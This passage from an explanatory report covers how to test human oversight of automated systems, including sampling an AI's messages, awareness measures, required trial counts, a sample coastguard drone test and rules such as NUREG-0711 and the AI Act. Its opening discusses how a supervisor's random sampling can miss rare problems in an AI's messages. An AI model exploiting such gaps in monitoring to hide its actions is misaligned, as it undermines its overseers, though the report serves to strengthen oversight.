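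A supervisor could instead read a random sample. METR estimates that at the height of the attack, about 60% of the messages concerned it. Five messages chosen at random from that period would have included at least one about the attack about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But if only one message in 1,000 showed a problem, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time. The reader would also have to recognise the problem, and METR's investigators found the messages hard to understand without a lot of context.

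## How can a design be tested, and what do standards require?

A small test of an interface will probably miss rare errors. Ratings and awareness scores are easier to collect because every participant provides them, but they are only loosely related to performance. A developer who wants to claim that an interface is safe therefore also has to count errors.

### Why liking an interface is weak evidence

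Designers often judge an interface by asking users whether they like it. In 1993 the usability researcher Robert Bailey reviewed studies in which people performed well with systems they disliked, or badly with systems they liked. He also described two studies in which designers' preferences did not match users' measured performance. Andre and Wickens discussed the same mismatch in 1995, and researchers now call it preference-performance dissociation.

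One likely reason is that users know how much effort a task took but not which errors they failed to notice. If a drone operator approves a route through a storm and the test ends before the drone reaches the storm, the operator has no reason to give the display a low rating. Similarly, participants tested by St. John and colleagues kept using a replay that did not help them find changes.

The timing of ratings may matter. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings* found that people's confidence in their accuracy, rated during a task, predicted performance better than their impressions afterwards. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, confidence was a poor guide to hidden faults, so testers still have to check the answers. Ratings remain useful for finding out whether people will use a display.

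### What awareness scores can show

Tests of situation awareness measure what operators know, which should be more closely related to safety than their preferences. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combined 14 earlier reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring it. The table compares the main methods with counting errors directly.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the simulation to ask questions (SAGAT) | Whether the operator knows a fact, such as which drone is low on fuel | The operator has to answer from memory, and may know the fact without acting on it |
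| Asking questions during the task | Whether the operator can find the fact, and how fast | The questions add work, and the operator may put them off until a quiet moment |
| Self-ratings | How well informed the operator feels | Operators cannot report what they missed |
| Eye tracking | Whether and when the operator looked at something | Looking does not prove understanding |
| Error counts | Whether the operator did the right thing | They do not explain the error, and rare errors may not occur during the test |

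SAGAT has the best supporting evidence. In 64 studies that used it as intended, it detected an expected difference between conditions 94% of the time. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all the evidence for its validity came from reviews by Endsley, who developed the technique.

The results also depend on how researchers use the method. They should wait at least three minutes before the first stop, space the stops three to six minutes apart at unpredictable times, and hide the display during the questions. FleetScape's missions lasted only seven minutes, so its three stops could not have followed this timing.

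Even a good awareness score is a weak predictor of how well someone will perform. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings awareness scores may not predict performance at all.

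Endsley had reported a much stronger link, with an average correlation of 0.46, but she included only correlations that were statistically significant or close to it. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers she had used and got 0.29.

The filter guarantees a high average because small studies can detect only strong correlations. The typical study had 24 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to be significant in a one-sided test. Endsley also gave a paper the top score for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. Based on Bakdash and colleagues' figures, a typical study had a 41% chance of finding any one correlation significant. If it tested three independent correlations, it had a 79% chance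 of getting the top score.

Endsley's reason for the filter was that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is a fair point, since knowing a drone's battery level will not help an operator spot a boat. But researchers can allow for this by deciding before the test which question should predict which error. For example, the coastguard operator's knowledge of the batteries should predict whether any drones run out of power.

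*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate link between situation awareness and performance. None of these averages shows that raising awareness through a display will reduce errors.

Eye tracking was more closely related to performance than written answers were in an experiment by de Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues (2018), reported in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*. For about ten minutes, 86 people watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. People who looked at more of the dials during crossings detected more crossings (a correlation of 0.78), while their written answers were weakly related to performance.

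This task favoured eye tracking, because anyone who looked at the right dial could see the answer. Approving a plan, like reading a mode label, also requires understanding. The stops were also more frequent than SAGAT guidance recommends. Mumaw and Billman add that researchers have validated only a few scanning patterns, for a small set of readings on one cockpit display, so a tester usually has no standard pattern for judging an operator's gaze.

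Awareness scores and eye tracking are therefore most useful for explaining an error. If operators accept a route through a storm, eye tracking can show whether they looked at the storm, and questions can show whether they knew it was there. The designer can then decide whether to make the storm more noticeable or its consequences clearer.

### How many trials does a safety claim need?

Suppose operators make no errors in a test. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a careless error might simply not have happened yet. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough trials for a 1% error rate to have no more than a 5% chance of producing a perfect result:

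0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 trials. A single error raises the number considerably.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, so 300 trials without an error rule out a rate above about 1%.

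Thirty operators who each judge ten plans provide 300 trials, but the trials are not independent because some operators are more careful than others and may miss fewer bad plans. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is how strongly one person's results are correlated. If r is 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to 300/2.8 = 107 independent ones. If no operator missed a bad plan, the test would then support a claim that the miss rate is below about 3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

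Tests with professionals are often much smaller. For example, Lau and colleagues' reactor experiment had six crews. If all six handled one unexpected fault without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 39%.

Comparing two interfaces also takes many trials. If operators accept 30% of wrong plans with the old display and 20% with the new one, a tester needs about 290 independent wrong plans per display for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With only 20 wrong plans per display, a result of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence that the displays perform equally well.

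### How testers make errors easier to observe

Waiting for errors to occur naturally would take too long. If a planning program is wrong once in 100 plans, an operator has to review about 29,900 plans to meet 299 wrong ones. At one plan a minute, that takes roughly 500 hours. Testers use several methods to learn more from a shorter test, but each changes what the result means.

Testers can deliberately make a quarter of the plans faulty, instead of one in 100, to get enough data to compare designs. However, operators soon learn to expect faulty plans. In studies pooled by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed fewer events outside the window after an earlier surprise, so a test with many faulty plans will probably underestimate how many faulty plans operators miss in real work. Testers can score each operator's first faulty plan separately, but this gives them only one result per operator.

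A difficult test scenario, such as one that combines a squall, a lost radio link and a low battery, can reveal a weakness that would not show up in routine missions. But a 20% error rate in that scenario adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate if such conditions occur on one mission in 100. Testers often don't know how common the conditions are, and they can't include a scenario that nobody has thought of.

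**Expert participants.** Professionals have the knowledge and habits of real operators, but they are expensive and scarce. Some of their habits come from the old interface and may make a new one look worse until they have practised with it. NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance for reviewing nuclear control rooms, recommends training participants until their performance stops improving, without rehearsing the test scenarios. It also advises against using members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews chosen because they perform well.

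Testers can record near misses by measuring how close two drones came to colliding, how long a low battery went unnoticed, or how often an operator approved a bad plan and cancelled it in time. Near misses are more common than accidents, so a short test can measure them, but the usual near miss may have a different cause from the rare accident. An interface with an "undo" button could even produce more near misses, because operators would recover from errors that would otherwise have done harm.

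Testers can also influence the results without meaning to. The NRC warns that they may give participants subtle cues or judge a favoured design too generously, and that participants may try to produce the results they think the testers want. It recommends using standard instructions and having people who did not do the analysis check it.

### A test for the coastguard interface

Suppose the coastguard wants to replace its planning interface for five drones. It recruits 30 trained operators, none of whom helped with the design. Each uses the old interface on one day and the new one on another, and half start with the new one. After practice, the first day begins with 20 correct plans, followed by one that sends a drone through a storm. Operators have no particular reason to expect a mistake then, so the testers score this plan separately.

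The rest of each day includes a quiet period and a busy one, in varying order.

| | Quiet period | Busy period |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Plans to review | 20, one every five minutes | 20, one a minute |
| Wrong plans | 5 | 5 |
| Mode changes the operator did not command | 2 | 2 |

Both periods have the same share of wrong plans, so operators have no reason to expect more mistakes in one than in the other. The mistakes should vary and might include a missing storm, an old battery reading or a search box over the wrong bay. The display should always contain the information needed to find them. Some of the right plans should look odd, such as a long detour around a hazard, so that operators who reject everything unfamiliar do not get a good score.

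For each mode change, testers record whether the operator noticed it and whether the next command was right for the new mode. The second measure would reveal when an operator sees the HOLD label but misjudges what "resume" will do.

Before the test, the coastguard should decide what counts as success. For instance, the new interface might have to reduce the number of wrong plans operators accept without raising the rejection rate for correct plans by more than five percentage points. Workload ratings and eye tracking can help explain the results but should not be used to judge success. Any SAGAT questions should be asked in separate missions, because a question about batteries may remind operators to check them.

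This test would produce 300 wrong plans per interface. Because each operator uses both interfaces, that is probably enough to detect a large difference, but not a small one. If operators made no errors in the 120 mode changes on an interface, the true error rate could still be about 2.5%, or higher after allowing for differences between operators. Only 15 people would encounter their first wrong plan on each interface. If all 15 noticed it, the true miss rate could still be 18%.

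The coastguard could reasonably use the results to choose between the two interfaces. The results would not be enough to show that operators hardly ever accept a bad plan, so the coastguard should keep recording errors and near misses after it introduces the new interface.

### What the rules require

A rule can require an interface to have a certain feature, or it can require the developer to show that people perform well with it. Inspectors can check for a feature by looking at the screen, but to check performance they have to test people on realistic tasks.

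US nuclear guidance covers testing and standards in separate documents. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) is the current edition of NUREG-0700, which NRC staff use to check the physical and functional characteristics of an interface. Its 15 sections include ones on displays, alarms and automation, and a new one on how the parts of an interface work together to support a crew.

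One guideline to check, from an older NRC edition, is that the interface should continuously show the current mode when the effect of an action depends on a mode the user chose earlier. The A320 in the Air Inter crash displayed the name of its active mode, so following this guideline does not rule out mode errors.

NUREG-0711 adds a test called integrated system validation. In a paper published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), John O'Hara describes it as performance-based testing of whether the hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation. The NRC asks for a complete and realistic simulator that includes the plant's delays, and for participants who are representative of the real operators.

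The applicant must specify which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. Each measure needs a criterion with a stated basis, such as an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system or expert judgement. The applicant should resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted. The applicant should also record the test's limitations. For example, a simulator may lack the real conflict between producing power and staying safe.

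Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness rules covers equipment that the crews of large aircraft use on the flight deck. The manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is meant for. Information must be clear and unambiguous, and the equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must help crews manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The rule requires evidence about how crews perform with the equipment as well as about its features, but it sets no maximum error rate.

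ISO 11064, an international standard for control centres, has seven parts on subjects from room layout to displays and controls. Designers who follow it should analyse the operators' tasks, involve users and allow for errors in the design. The last part covers evaluation. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and each project team has to choose criteria that suit its own control room.

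Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias. Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments knew that the computer made mistakes but still accepted many of its wrong plans, so being aware of the bias may not be enough to resist it.

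| Rule or guidance | Features of the interface | Evidence of human performance |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0700 | Detailed guidelines | Left to NUREG-0711 |
| NUREG-0711 | Checked against guidelines | Simulator tests with representative operators |
| Section 25.1302 | Clear information, predictable behaviour, help with errors | Manufacturer must show that trained crews can do their tasks safely |
| ISO 11064 | Principles for displays, controls and rooms | Evaluation against criteria chosen for the project |
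| AI Act, Article 14 | Means to understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no test or error rate |

Other parts of the AI Act require developers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance. A developer could meet that requirement by testing only the AI, which would not show whether supervisors catch its mistakes.

The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A coding agent is not automatically high-risk, because the category depends on what people use a system for.

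Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the drones and ships in this field either. The Act excludes military systems and leaves civil drones and marine equipment mainly to sector-specific laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account when they are updated. For autonomous cargo ships, the International Maritime Organization's roadmap scheduled a voluntary code for 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032.
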